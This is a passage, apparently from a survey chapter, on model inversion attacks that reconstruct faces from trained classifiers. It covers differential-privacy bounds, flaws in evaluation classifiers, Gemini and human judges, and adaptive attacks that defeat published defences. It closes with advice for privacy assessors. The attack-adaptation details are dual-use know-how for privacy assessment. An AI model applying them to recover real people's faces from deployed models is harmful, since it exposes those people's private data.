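Enough noise can hide facts about a whole population, but it may also make the model unreliable. In the warfarin study, Fredrikson and colleagues tested private versions of the dosing model and found that noise strong enough to stop inversion raised patients' health risks. The noise obscured the link between genes and dose, which doctors needed as much as the attacker did.

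### The test on handwritten digits

Zhang and colleagues tested whether differential privacy stops a generative attack. They found it hard to train useful face recognisers with the added noise, so they used MNIST digits and a small network with two hidden layers. The private data were the digits 0 to 4, and the generator was trained on the digits 5 to 9. They also gave the attacker a copy of each private digit with its centre masked. They evaluated the results with a separate convolutional network trained on all ten digits.

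"The Secret Revealer" tested its attack on one network trained without noise and four trained with differential privacy, at privacy budgets (ε) of 9.89, 4.94, 0.98 and 0.10. At every budget, the attack scored higher than the generator alone. Tightening the budget hardly helped, and the attack sometimes did better against the more private network, as when ε fell from about 1 to 0.1. The paper concluded that differential privacy in its usual form is "of little avail" against the attack, because it hides the presence of one record and is not designed to hide the features of a class.

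The explanation is sound, but the experiment reveals little about people. Each class was a digit written by many people, and the shapes of digits are common knowledge. With about 7,000 images per digit, even a privacy budget of 0.1 places no meaningful limit on what the network can reveal about the class as a whole. The generator was also a weak baseline because it had not been trained on the digits it had to complete. Beating it shows that the network had learned the shapes of 0 to 4, as it was trained to do.

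The apparent benefit of a tighter privacy budget is also doubtful. Zhang and colleagues lowered the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 for the most private network, so the budget and the learning rate changed together. They suggest that limiting what a network learns from individual examples may push it towards the general features of a class, but this comparison cannot separate that effect from the effect of slower training. They also published the accuracies only as a plot.

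*Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes a scheme that aims to stop inversion by extending differential privacy from records to classes and subclasses. When the class is a disease or a digit, a strict guarantee for the whole class would hide what the network is supposed to learn.

### Provable limits on reconstruction

Recovering an image takes much more information than detecting its presence, so a privacy budget too loose to hide membership may still prevent reconstruction. *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli, 2026) calculates how loose the budget can be. It uses a variant of differential privacy in which a budget of ρ also limits the information the model can carry about one record to ρ nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A ρ of about 1.05 implies an ε of 8 with δ = 0.00001.

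Their lower bound holds for any private training method and any attack, even if the attacker knows every other training record. For a record of d numbers that follow a standard bell curve independently of one another, it simplifies to

relative error ≥ exp(−2ρ/d)

where a relative error of 1 is what the attacker gets by always guessing the average. If the attacker already knows that the records lie in a flat subspace of s dimensions, s replaces d. The table compares a 64 by 64 colour image with a record confined to 100 dimensions.

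| Budget ρ | Smallest possible error, 12,288 dimensions | Smallest possible error, 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.98% | 98% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 82% |
| 100 | 98% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 85% | Practically 0% |

A generator gives an attacker this kind of knowledge by limiting the search to images it can make from perhaps 100 latent numbers. Those images form a curved set, while the theorem covers flat ones, so the second column is only a rough guide. Still, it suggests that the budget an owner needs depends on both the number of pixels and what the attacker knows about faces.

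Cairney-Leeming and colleagues also give an attack on private linear regression that succeeds once ρ is well above d. In a trained model, the gradients from all the training records and from the penalty on large weights sum to zero. The attacker adds up the known gradients to get a multiple of the missing image, distorted by the privacy noise. The attack applies only to linear models, so reconstruction from a deep network may become possible at a different threshold.

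*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (2023) found that two algorithms with the same privacy budget ε can differ in how well they resist reconstruction. The risk also depends on what the attacker already knows, and *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) states its bounds relative to a baseline risk. The generator-only control measures such a baseline for faces.

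### Protecting all of one person's photographs

The lower bound assumes that the missing record is independent of the others. This assumption fails badly when the missing record is a photograph of Anna and the attacker already has 29 others of her. That attacker knows her face and is missing only details such as the pose or background. Her face is still secret from an attacker who has only the trained network, but limiting what that attacker can learn about any one photograph does not protect it.

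User-level differential privacy protects all of a user's records together rather than each record separately. *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (2025) defines two data sets as neighbours if they differ only in one user's data, however many records that user contributed. For a network trained on faces, the guarantee compares the real network with one trained on someone else's photographs under Anna's name. If Anna's whole set of photographs is independent of everyone else's, the information bound of Cairney-Leeming and colleagues applies to the set, and so to her face.

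A very strict guarantee of this kind would defeat the purpose of a face recogniser. If someone else's photographs had stood under Anna's name, a network with 1,000 classes would label a new picture of her "Anna" about once in 1,000 times. With δ = 0, the definition then limits the real network's chance of recognising her to

e^ε / 1,000

At ε = 1, that is 0.3%. For the network to recognise her 95% of the time, ε must be at least ln 950, or about 6.9. The same reasoning gives a minimum ρ of about 6.4.

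That minimum is still far below the number of dimensions in an image. With ρ = 6.4 and a face confined to 100 dimensions, the formula implies that the attacker's error is at least 88% as large as that of a blind guess. In principle, a network could therefore recognise Anna reliably without allowing an accurate reconstruction of her face, though the calculation does not show that any training method achieves this. A large squared error also does not guarantee that she would be unrecognisable. An attacker who learned only her sex, age, hair colour and a few distinctive features would still get most of the numbers describing her face wrong, but someone who knew her might recognise the picture.

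## Does a high attack score mean that a face was recovered?

Researchers rarely ask people to judge whether someone who knew Anna would recognise her reconstructed face. Nearly all the attack accuracies quoted so far come from an evaluation classifier trained on the same private photographs as the target model. When researchers replaced that classifier with other judges, the scores of some well-known attacks fell by more than half.

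### What the evaluation classifier checks

Zhang and colleagues introduced this test in 2019 because earlier researchers had mostly judged reconstructions by eye. An image might contain meaningless features that fit only the target network, so they used a different network to evaluate it.

This precaution does not help with patterns that both networks have learned. The evaluation network learns from the same photographs and sorts faces into the same 530 or 1,000 people, so both networks can pick up the same non-robust features. An attack that adds these invisible patterns to a stranger's face can then make both networks classify it as the target person.

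The judge also has to match every face to someone in the data, with no option for "none of them". A stranger who looks a little more like Anna than like anyone else in the data therefore counts as Anna, even without any invisible pattern.

The human test of the 2015 attack avoided this problem, because workers could answer that the person was not among the five photographs. Two later studies asked an easier question. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (2023), which introduced the LOKT attack, showed workers five real photographs of a person and asked which of two reconstructions was closer. Workers chose LOKT's reconstruction over one from the older BREP-MI attack 64% of the time. In a similar test in *Prediction Exposes Your Face* (2024), people preferred the paper's own attack to RLBMI 74% of the time. These tests show which attack people preferred, but the preferred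 face could still be unrecognisable.

### Asking a different kind of judge

Ho, Koh and colleagues re-evaluated 27 attack set-ups in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (2025, revised 2026), using Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model that accepts images as well as text. They expected Gemini to share fewer of the target model's weaknesses because it was trained on different data and for a different task.

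They showed Gemini each reconstruction beside four real photographs of the targeted person and asked whether it depicted the same person. They told it to allow for ageing, lighting, hairstyles and glasses, and to answer only yes or no. Judging about 72,000 images cost roughly $21.

The table shows selected results. The last two columns show how often the evaluation classifier passed the images that Gemini accepted and the images that Gemini rejected, with Gemini's answers treated as correct. The ResNet networks were trained on FaceScrub and the VGG16 networks on CelebA.

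| Attack and target | Generator's data | Standard score | Gemini's score | Accepted images passed | Rejected images passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug and Play, ResNet-18 | FFHQ | 91.4% | 28.4% | 95% | 90% |
| Plug and Play, ResNet-152 | FFHQ | 86.8% | 30.3% | 91% | 85% |
| IF-GMI, ResNet-18 | FFHQ | 95.9% | 34.5% | 98% | 95% |
| IF-GMI, ResNet-18 | MetFaces | 72.5% | 1.6% | 91% | 72% |
| PLG-MI, VGG16 | CelebA | 98.7% | 73.7% | 98% | 99% |
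| PLG-MI, VGG16 | FFHQ | 88.7% | 48.5% | 89% | 88% |
| LOMMA, VGG16 | CelebA | 90.1% | 79.9% | 90% | 91% |
| KED-MI, VGG16 | CelebA | 73.1% | 69.5% | 75% | 70% |
| KED-MI, VGG16 | FFHQ | 42.5% | 38.1% | 44% | 41% |

No set-up reached 80% with Gemini as the judge, although several had standard scores above 90%. The size of the drop varied widely. It was 63 percentage points for Plug and Play on ResNet-18 and four for KED-MI on VGG16. The ranking of the attacks also changed. On VGG16 with public images from CelebA, PLG-MI scored higher than LOMMA with the evaluation classifier but lower with Gemini.

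### How much a pass is worth

Take 1,000 Plug and Play reconstructions from the ResNet-18 network. At the published rates, they divide as follows.

| | Gemini accepts | Gemini rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation classifier passes | 269 | 645 | 914 |
| Evaluation classifier fails | 15 | 71 | 86 |
| Total | 284 | 716 | 1,000 |

Before seeing the classifier's verdict, the chance that an image shows the right person is 28%. Bayes' rule gives the chance after a pass:

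(0.2837 × 0.9458) / (0.2837 × 0.9458 + 0.7163 × 0.9009) ≈ 0.29

A pass therefore raises the chance that an image shows the right person only from 28% to 29%, because the classifier passes nearly every image. A fail is slightly more informative, since only 15 of the 86 failed images, about 17%, show the right person.

The classifier accepts failed reconstructions far more often than ordinary portraits. As a control, Ho and colleagues labeled random portraits from FFHQ with the names of random people from FaceScrub and ran them through the same classifier. It assigned 0.94% of them to the named person, compared with 89.04% of the failed reconstructions in this test. At the 0.94% rate, only about seven of the 716 rejected images in the table would have passed, and an image that passed would have had a 97% chance of showing the right person. MaxViT, a second classifier with a different design,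 passed 0.22% of the random portraits and 74% of the failed reconstructions.

Classifiers' ratings have also matched people's fairly well for gradient inversion, another kind of reconstruction, which does not involve maximising a class score. *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images* (Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues, 2023) ranked 14 networks by how recognisable people found the images reconstructed from them, then compared that ranking with automatic ones. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, a common measure of structural similarity scored 0.29. The more accurate of two classifiers scored 0.70 and the other 0.50. Classifiers seem to become unreliable when an attacker has optimised the images to score highly on a similar network.

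Ho and colleagues conclude that many failed reconstructions are Type I adversarial examples, images that a model puts in the same class as a real photograph although an ideal observer would tell them apart. This definition includes any failed reconstruction that the target network accepts, whatever the cause. It covers both a stranger's face with an invisible pattern and the face of a stranger who resembles the target.

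The control does not separate these two cases. A random portrait may differ from the named person in sex, age and hair colour, whereas an attack steers its images towards someone who shares those traits. A fairer comparison would use photographs of strangers that the target network already confuses with the person. The results for BREP-MI, the label-only attack, suggest that real likeness plays some part. BREP-MI has no gradients to help it build invisible patterns efficiently, yet the evaluation classifier still passed 79% of the images that Gemini rejected.

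### The generator trained on paintings

The most striking Gemini result was for IF-GMI with the MetFaces generator. Qiu and colleagues had reported a standard score of 94.9% for this combination. When Ho and colleagues repeated the attack, the standard score was 72.5%, and Gemini accepted only 1.56% of the images. At these rates, an image that passes the evaluation classifier has about a 2% chance of showing the right person.

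Gemini may have rejected some faces for looking painted, since the instructions did not tell it to ignore artistic style. Even so, a good image prior apparently matters more than the standard scores implied, because an attack with a poor prior can still find images that both networks classify as the target person. Switching IF-GMI from FFHQ to MetFaces lowered its standard score by about a quarter, which suggested that a flexible attack could largely make up for a poor generator, but it lowered Gemini's count by more than nine tenths. For PLG-MI, replacing CelebA with FFHQ lowered the standard score by 10 points and Gemini's by 25.

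### Testing the new judge

These conclusions depend on whether Gemini can tell if two pictures show the same person. On real FaceScrub photographs, it classified 94% of same-person pairs and 4% of different-person pairs as matches. ChatGPT-5 refused to answer more than three quarters of the questions. After Ho and colleagues removed the wording about identity, it did about as well as Gemini.

Models of this kind are not especially good at recognising faces. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) asked openly available models whether pairs of photographs from six standard tests showed the same person. The best model was right 81% of the time on average, compared with 97% for a specialised face recogniser and 50% for guessing. On pairs taken up to 30 years apart, its accuracy was only 66%. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel found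 that such models can describe a person's age and sex but often miss the details that establish identity. They did not test Gemini, because the data sets' licences did not allow them to use commercial models.

Failed reconstructions are harder to judge than random strangers because they may resemble the target. To check Gemini's judgments of them, Ho and colleagues showed each of 300 reconstructions from ten set-ups to four people and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. The published percentages imply the following counts.

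| | People said same person | People said different person |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini said yes | 59 | 35 |
| Gemini said no | 3 | 118 |

Gemini said yes to 95.16% of the images that people accepted and to 22.88% of those they rejected. Its "no" answers are reliable, since people agreed with 118 of 121, but they agreed with only 59 of its 94 "yes" answers (63%). A "yes" from Gemini is still far more informative than a pass from the evaluation classifier, because people accepted only 29% of the images overall.

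On this sample, Gemini accepted about 50% more images than people did, so its scores may overstate how many faces the attacks recovered. But the same correction would not work for every set-up. Gemini accepted only 1.56% of the MetFaces images, which would be impossible if it wrongly accepted 22.88% of failures there too.

The filtering also removed 85 of the 300 images, presumably because the four people had split evenly on whether the face was the right one. Any score that sorts images into successes and failures does not show these borderline cases.

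Another comparison checked both automatic judges against human judgement. Of the images that people had rejected, the evaluation classifier accepted 43.70% and Gemini accepted 15.13%. (Ho and colleagues do not explain why Gemini's figure differs from the earlier 22.88%; the samples were probably different.) The evaluation classifier is still clearly the worse judge, but 43.70% is much lower than the headline rates of up to 99%, which treat Gemini's answers as the truth. Only one of the 23 set-ups without a defence had a rate below 43.70% when measured against Gemini's answers.

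This milder figure would make a pass better evidence of a match, though the standard score would still be too high. Suppose that 29% of images are true matches and that the classifier passes 95% of them, as it did for Plug and Play on ResNet-18. If it also passes 43.70% of the rest, a pass raises the chance of a match from 29% to 47%.

The evaluation classifier's results give another reason not to treat Gemini's answers as the truth. In most set-ups, the classifier passed the images that Gemini accepted and those it rejected at almost the same rate, even where it failed many images. For KED-MI with the FFHQ generator, the rates were 44% and 41%. If the accepted images showed the right people, an accurate classifier should have recognised most of them. Ho and colleagues attribute such misses to differences between FFHQ faces and the CelebA photographs used to train the classifier. Gemini may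 also have accepted many faces that only looked similar to the right people, in which case the classifier had no reason to favour them.

Varying the test did not change the overall result much. The newer Gemini 2.5 gave Plug and Play on ResNet-18 a score of 29.08%. Rewording the question moved the score by about three points, and changing the reference photographs moved it by less than one. The measurement is therefore stable, but it could still be wrong if the judge makes the same mistake each time.

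### When the standard score is too low

The evaluation classifier can also undercount recovered faces. In *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025) attacked models that answer questions about pictures. They trained each model on FaceScrub photographs paired with a question asking who was pictured, then searched a StyleGAN2 generator for a face that would make the model answer with a chosen name. The figures below are all for FaceScrub.

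| Target | Inception-v3 | Multimodal judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 38% | 61% | 57% |
| InternVL2.5 | 25% | 55% | 53% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 15% | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13% | 32% | 54% |

Here the standard classifier gave the lowest score every time. These targets differ from Inception-v3 in design and training, and many models of this type don't update their image-processing part while learning the new task. They may therefore share fewer invisible patterns with the classifier, which would make an image that fools the target less likely to fool the classifier too.

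The human scores need some caution, because they stay between 53 and 57% while both automatic scores vary widely. Either the four models leaked about equally, or the question people answered did not separate good reconstructions from poor ones. The multimodal judge's score was close to the human score for LLaVA but 22 points lower for Qwen2.5-VL.

### Giving the judge different features

*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* tests the role of invisible patterns more directly. Smith, Torp and Breuer adversarially trained a second judge with the same Inception-v3 design as the usual one, then gave both judges the same saved images.

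Their reasoning built on *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*. If a target model relies heavily on non-robust features, which people can't see, an attack may add them to the reconstructed face. An ordinary judge model will use these features to identify the face, but an adversarially trained one will mostly ignore them. If the target relies on visible features instead, the reconstruction may lack the invisible features that an ordinary judge model uses, so that model may fail to recognise a good likeness.

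The results below are for Plug and Play attacks on ResNet-152 networks. The last column gives the FaceNet distance from the reconstruction to the nearest training photograph of the person.

| Training of the target | FaceScrub, ordinary judge | FaceScrub, robust judge | CelebA, ordinary judge | CelebA, robust judge | FaceNet distance, FaceScrub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.3% | 46.3% | 45.9% | 51.8% | 0.806 |
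| Adversarial, weaker | 67.6% | 93.4% | 41.5% | 71.3% | 0.758 |
| Adversarial, stronger | 43.0% | 90.1% | 26.6% | 73.4% | 0.849 |

On FaceScrub, changing the judge reverses the conclusion about which network leaks more. With the ordinary judge, the attack scores 82.3% on the undefended network and 43.0% on the strongly adversarially trained one. With the robust judge, it scores 46.3% and 90.1%. Differences in accuracy cannot explain this, because the judges correctly identified 96.9% and 93.3% of real FaceScrub photographs. The same reversal appeared with IF-GMI, where switching to the robust judge lowered the undefended network's score from 97.6% to 75.4% and raised the strongly trained one's from 67.7% to 97.5%.

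Smith, Torp and Breuer do not treat either judge as correct. The robust judge shares both its training photographs and its training method with the adversarially trained targets, so it has its own version of the original problem. On FaceScrub, it was even trained with the same limit on pixel changes as the more strongly trained of the two targets. Some of the 90.1% could therefore come from features that the judge and the target share but that would not convince a person, even if such features are usually more visible. FaceNet was trained on other photographs, and its results do not fully match either judge's. By its measure, the weakly adversarially trained network's reconstructions are closest to the real faces, followed by the undefended network's and then the strongly trained network's.

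### One explanation for both results

Shared non-robust features would account for the main findings of both studies. When the target and the judge are both ordinary networks, invisible patterns that raise the target's score also raise the judge's, which inflates the measured attack success. Replacing the judge with Gemini or with an adversarially trained network removes much of that inflation. On ordinary ResNet-152 networks trained on FaceScrub and attacked with Plug and Play, the attack scored 30% with Gemini as the judge, compared with 87% under the standard evaluation in the same study. In the other study, it scored 46% with the robust judge, compared with 82% under the standard evaluation. The explanation also covers the opposite case, in which an ordinary judge underrates faces from an adversarially trained network.

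Lookalikes alone could not produce these scores. The robust judge must also choose one of the 530 people, so it should still accept a stranger who visibly resembles the target. Its lower score for the undefended network therefore suggests that the ordinary judge was accepting images because of patterns invisible to people. Lookalikes may explain why Gemini, which can reject a match, gave an even lower score, though the two studies judged different sets of images.

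The CelebA results fit this explanation less well. If invisible patterns had inflated the ordinary judge's scores, the undefended network's score should have fallen under the robust judge, but it rose from 45.9% to 51.8%. On a second network design, DenseNet-169, it rose from 50.3% to 68.1%. The robust judge was less accurate on real CelebA photographs (83.4% compared with 91.2%), so greater accuracy does not explain the rise. Gemini's scores were also closer to the standard ones on CelebA than on FaceScrub, although those attacks used different methods and mostly smaller images. Invisible patterns may matter less for networks trained on CelebA.

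### What remains of the gap

Neither study re-evaluated the classic attack's images. Ho and colleagues covered only attacks that search through a generator, and Smith, Torp and Breuer used Plug and Play and IF-GMI. The attacks evaluated with Gemini also did not include the original generative attack of 2019, which scored 28 to 46%, so the direct comparison behind the gap still relies on one evaluation classifier.

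A new evaluation model is unlikely to raise the classic attack's score on faces. The attack scored 0% even with an evaluation model that tends to accept too many images, and its reconstructions looked like meaningless patterns. Its 40% score on handwritten digits is more open to doubt.

The generative attacks keep a clear lead, but a smaller one than their standard scores suggest. With generators trained on suitable photographs, Gemini classified as matches 27 to 47% of the faces that Plug and Play produced from undefended FaceScrub networks, and 66 to 80% of those that KED-MI and LOMMA produced from CelebA networks with CelebA as the public data. It classified only 4% of pairs of real photographs showing different people as matches on FaceScrub, and 8% on CelebA. Even if Gemini matches lookalikes too often, the attacks evidently recover something about the person's appearance.

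The new results also make the classic attack's 0% harder to explain. In the undefended set-ups, evaluation classifiers accepted between 41 and 99% of the generated faces that Gemini rejected, yet the judge in the 2019 test rejected the classic attack's noise. One possible explanation is that the noise consists mostly of quirks of one network, which a generator may filter out while keeping patterns that other networks share. Another is that the generated faces may pass partly because they do look somewhat like the target.

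## What an inversion test can tell a privacy assessor

The classic attack's pixel search returns only noise on deep networks, but that failure does not show that their training data is private. In a 2019 test by Zhang and colleagues, the classic attack scored 0% on a ResNet-152 face recogniser and the generative attack scored 44% on the same network, so an assessor who had run only the classic attack would have wrongly declared the network safe.

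### What a failure and a success establish

How exposed a network is to a given attacker depends on the best attack that this attacker could run. Each attack that an assessor actually tries therefore gives a lower limit:

exposure ≥ share of faces that the attack recovers

A failed attack shows only that the network leaks at least zero information, which is true of every network. Repeating the attack does not help. If 300 independent attempts produce no recognisable face, that attack's success rate is probably below 1%, but a different attack on the same network could still succeed every time. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* reports that inversion failed even on a network that had memorised nearly all of its training photographs under shuffled labels.

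A successful attack is more informative than a failed one. It sets a lower limit on how much the model leaks, but only to attackers with similar access, public data and computing power. The limit also depends on how the reconstructions are scored. If a classifier assigns 90% of them to the right person but most of the faces look like someone else, the lower limit is well below 90%.

### Defences that work against one attack

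Several training methods aim to make face recognisers harder to invert. Researchers have usually tested these defences with Plug and Play at its published settings, even when a defence alters the gradients that the attack follows. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer retested the defences with adaptive attacks. They changed the loss that Plug and Play minimises and raised its learning rate, but kept the same generator and trained networks.

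The table covers ResNet-152 networks trained on FaceScrub, with an Inception-v3 judge. The last column gives the highest score from the standard attack and two adapted versions.

| Training method | What it changes | Standard attack | Best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| MID | Limits the information about the image in the network's internal features | 39.1% | 59.0% |
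| BiDO | Weakens the link between images and features, and strengthens the link between features and labels | 75.4% | 87.6% |
| TL-DMI | Trains only the deeper layers on private data | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| RoLSS | Removes the residual connection in the last stage | 47.4% | 63.1% |
| RoLSS-SSF | Weakens that connection instead of removing it | 34.3% | 49.2% |
| MIDRE | Erases random parts of the training images | 45.6% | 70.4% |
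| Trap-MID | Plants a trigger pattern for each person, which draws the search away from faces | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| NegLS | Makes the network overconfident | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| MixUp | Trains on blends of two images and their labels | 48.8% | 90.6% |

Measured leakage rose by a factor of 1.16 for BiDO and 6.59 for NegLS, with the other networks in between. NegLS leaked the least of the eight defences under the standard attack but ranked fifth under the strongest. NegLS and Trap-MID mainly disrupt the attacker's search, so a network can get a low leakage score even though it still contains the information.

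MixUp is commonly used to improve accuracy and isn't meant to protect privacy. An owner who ran only the standard attack might still conclude that it cut leakage by two fifths, but nearly all of that apparent reduction disappears under the adapted attack.

AT-AT, the network that Torp and colleagues had trained to rely on invisible patterns, still scored 5.8% after the changes. But that score comes from attacks that failed, and someone may still find one that works.

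Adapting an attack means changing more than one setting. Smith, Torp and Breuer point out that a different loss and a higher learning rate were tested only separately when NegLS was introduced, so the increase was missed. The same changes also do not help in every case. When Smith, Torp and Breuer applied them to IF-GMI, the score on the NegLS network rose from 8.7% to 53.2%, but the score on the undefended network fell from 97.6% to 90.8% with one version and 78.1% with the other. On CelebA, the best Plug and Play score for NegLS rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%. An assessor therefore has to try several attacks on each network and report the highest result.

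Other measures confirm that the increase on FaceScrub is not just an artifact of the usual judge. With the adversarially trained judge, the best score rose from 6.9% to 47.6% for NegLS and from 23.2% to 65.5% for Trap-MID. The distance between the NegLS reconstructions and the real photographs in FaceNet's feature space also fell, from 1.217 to 0.796. The standard attack on the undefended network reached about the same distance, 0.806.

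### Blocked gradients in quantised models

Gradients can also disappear for reasons unrelated to privacy. Companies often quantise a trained network, storing its weights and intermediate values with 8 or fewer bits instead of 32, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Rounding turns smooth changes into steps, and the gradient between steps is zero, so a white-box attacker can't use it to work out how to change the image.

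Liu and Zhu (2026), in *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks*, tried PLG-MI on two 8-bit palmprint recognisers. It failed on both, because the gradient was zero for one and the software could not compute it for the other. Attacks that use only the network's scores or labels still recovered people's palmprints, so an assessor who tried only PLG-MI would have missed the privacy risk.

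The next table shows their results for a ResNet-50 that recognises 50 people. An attempt counted as a success only if both the target model and a separate ResNet-101 assigned the image to the right person.

| Precision | Test accuracy | RLBMI (uses scores) | BREP-MI (uses labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.0% | 54% | 20% |
| 8-bit | 98.0% | 40% | 30% |
| 6-bit | 98.0% | 28% | 18% |
| 4-bit | 60.1% | 32% | 20% |

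Lowering precision did not reliably improve privacy. Going from 6 to 4 bits reduced accuracy by 38 points without reducing leakage. With only 50 people, differences of a few points could be chance, and so could the rise for BREP-MI at 8 bits. On faces, going from 32 to 4 bits lowered RLBMI's success only from 57.9% to 53.6%. On irises, the same change lowered it from 90.7% to 34.0%, but it also left the network almost useless, with accuracy down from 95.2% to 21.3%.

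Liu and Zhu also explain why information theory does not guarantee in general that quantising a model reduces the information its predictions contain about the input. Rounding a finished output cannot add such information, but quantising the weights and internal values changes the computation that produces the output. The new predictions are therefore not just rounded copies of the old ones and need not contain less information.

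A white-box attacker could work around the missing gradient by training substitute networks from labels and attacking those, as LOKT does. The attacker could also replace the zero slope of the rounding step with an approximate one, as Liu and Zhu do when they tune their own quantised networks.

### Protection that depends on access

Some defences protect against only one kind of attacker. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can send images to a service but sees only the predicted label. For each query, the service classifies many copies of the image with random noise added and combines the answers into one label, so small changes to the query rarely change the label.

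Label-only inversion needs those changes to guide its search. On a face classifier, the defence cut the attack's success rate from 73% to 4%. At a milder setting, the attack succeeded 21% of the time and the classifier was still 98.4% accurate. Training with differential privacy gave about the same protection only when accuracy dropped to 61.7%.

These figures do not apply to someone who has a copy of the weights, because that person can run the network without the added noise. The difference in access probably also explains why these results seem to contradict Smith, Torp and Breuer, who found that robust networks tend to leak more. A label-only attacker needs to find the decision boundary, which is harder when the label is stable. A white-box attacker follows gradients instead, and a robust network's gradients contain more of the visible face.

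### Re-scoring the defences

Changing the model used to evaluate an attack's results can change the ranking of defences, even when the attack stays the same. Ho and colleagues ran the Plug and Play attack against five ResNet-101 networks trained on FaceScrub and compared evaluations from Inception-v3 and Gemini. One of the defences, TTS, is a variant of RoLSS that trains the complete network first, then removes the residual connection and continues training.

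| Training method | Test accuracy | Inception-v3 | Gemini | Gemini's rejects that Inception-v3 passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.9% | 84.7% | 28.7% | 82.7% |
| RoLSS | 93.0% | 43.5% | 19.5% | 40.7% |
| TTS | 94.2% | 42.5% | 18.4% | 39.4% |
| TL-DMI | 92.5% | 34.2% | 25.1% | 31.3% |
| NegLS | 92.2% | 16.6% | 10.5% | 14.9% |

TL-DMI appears to protect better than RoLSS and TTS when scored with Inception-v3, but worse than both, and barely better than ordinary training, when scored with Gemini. The one-point difference between RoLSS and TTS means little because rewording the question moved Gemini's scores by about three points, but TL-DMI differs from both by more than that.

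A short calculation shows where TL-DMI's apparent advantage comes from. Let s be the share of reconstructions that really show the right person, t the share of those that the judge passes, and f the share of the others that it passes. The published attack accuracy is then

A = s · t + (1 − s) · f

If Gemini's answers are correct, good reconstructions account for about 26 points of the undefended network's 84.7%, and bad ones for about 59. For TL-DMI's 34.2%, the figures are about 11 and 23. Bad reconstructions therefore account for 36 of the 51 points by which the score fell. Most of the other 15 points were lost because Inception-v3 passed only 43% of the images that Gemini accepted from the TL-DMI network, compared with 90% of those from the undefended network.

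Ho and colleagues offer a plausible reason. Training on the private photographs adjusted every layer of Inception-v3, the judge, but only the deeper layers of the TL-DMI network, the target. The two networks therefore share fewer features, so patterns that raise the target's score are less likely to raise the judge's. A defence can improve its published score by making the target less like the judge.

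It might seem possible to correct old scores by solving the formula for s:

s = (A − f) / (t − f)

For the undefended network, t and f are only seven points apart, so a one-point error in A changes s by about 14 points, and someone has to judge the images again.

### Do published scores overstate or understate the risk?

Ho and colleagues conclude that researchers have overestimated the threat from model inversion, while Smith, Torp and Breuer conclude that standard tests significantly underestimate leakage.

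These conclusions are largely compatible because they concern different parts of the problem. Ho and colleagues argue that f is high, so A exaggerates what a given attack recovered. Smith, Torp and Breuer argue mainly that a better attack would recover more, which would raise s. A published score can therefore exaggerate what a weak attack recovered and still understate what a strong one could recover. Both groups also agree that the standard judge can miss good reconstructions, especially those from networks whose features differ from its own.

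The net effect is still disputed. For an undefended ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub, Gemini accepted 30% of the standard attack's images and the adversarially trained judge accepted 46%. The same judge accepted 76% of the adapted attack's images. If people also accepted 76% of those, the usual published scores of 82 to 87% would be only slightly too high, and many defended networks would leak far more than their owners believe. If people still accepted only 30%, most of the adapted attack's gain would consist of patterns that classifiers share.

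Ho and colleagues changed how reconstructions were judged but kept the attack fixed, while Smith, Torp and Breuer adapted the attack without using human raters or a multimodal model. The deciding experiment would need both changes. It would run the standard and adapted attacks on the same defended and undefended networks, then mix the results with faces from the generator alone and photographs of lookalikes. People who do not know the source of each image would say whether it shows the target or someone else.

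The existing evidence suggests at least part of the gain is real. Adapting the attack on the undefended network reduced the distance measured by FaceNet, which was trained on other photographs, from 0.806 to 0.712. But this distance does not measure how many of the faces a person would recognise.

### What a sound assessment reports

Zhou and colleagues compare attacks by the access they need, the knowledge and image prior they assume, what they recover, and when they fail. An assessor needs the same information about each test, along with controls that separate what the network revealed from what the attacker already had.

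The assessor first considers what access an attacker would have, because it determines which attacks matter. If customers receive the model, the assessor has to test white-box attacks. If they can only send queries, score-based and label-only attacks are the more direct test, although white-box attacks would become relevant if someone stole the weights.

The report should also name the public data and confirm that no one appears in both the public and private images. It should describe how closely the two sets match, because a generator trained on unsuitable images can make a leaking network look safe.

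Running the generator without the target network produces random faces for a baseline, which the same judges should score. A reconstruction score of 40% is stronger evidence of a privacy leak if random faces score 1% than if they score 30%. Photographs of lookalikes make a stricter baseline because they show how often a judge accepts a stranger of the right age, sex and hair colour.

When an attack fails, the assessor should run it on an undefended network of the same design to show that the attack can work. The target's own score for the image helps explain the failure. If the score stays low, the search got stuck and needs different settings. If it is high but every judge rejects the image, the attack has found an adversarial example, and a better image prior may help. The classic attack on deep networks usually fails in this second way.

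The report should give results from human judges and from at least two models that differ in both training data and task, because two classifiers trained on the same private photographs are too alike. It should also give results per person and per image, because an average success rate of 10% could mean that a tenth of the people are fully exposed or that the attack recovers every person's face in a tenth of its attempts.

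Finally, the assessor has to state whether each class represents one person. If the classes are diseases, a convincing reconstruction may not expose any patient, and a membership test or an attempt to recover individual records would be more relevant.

### A worked example

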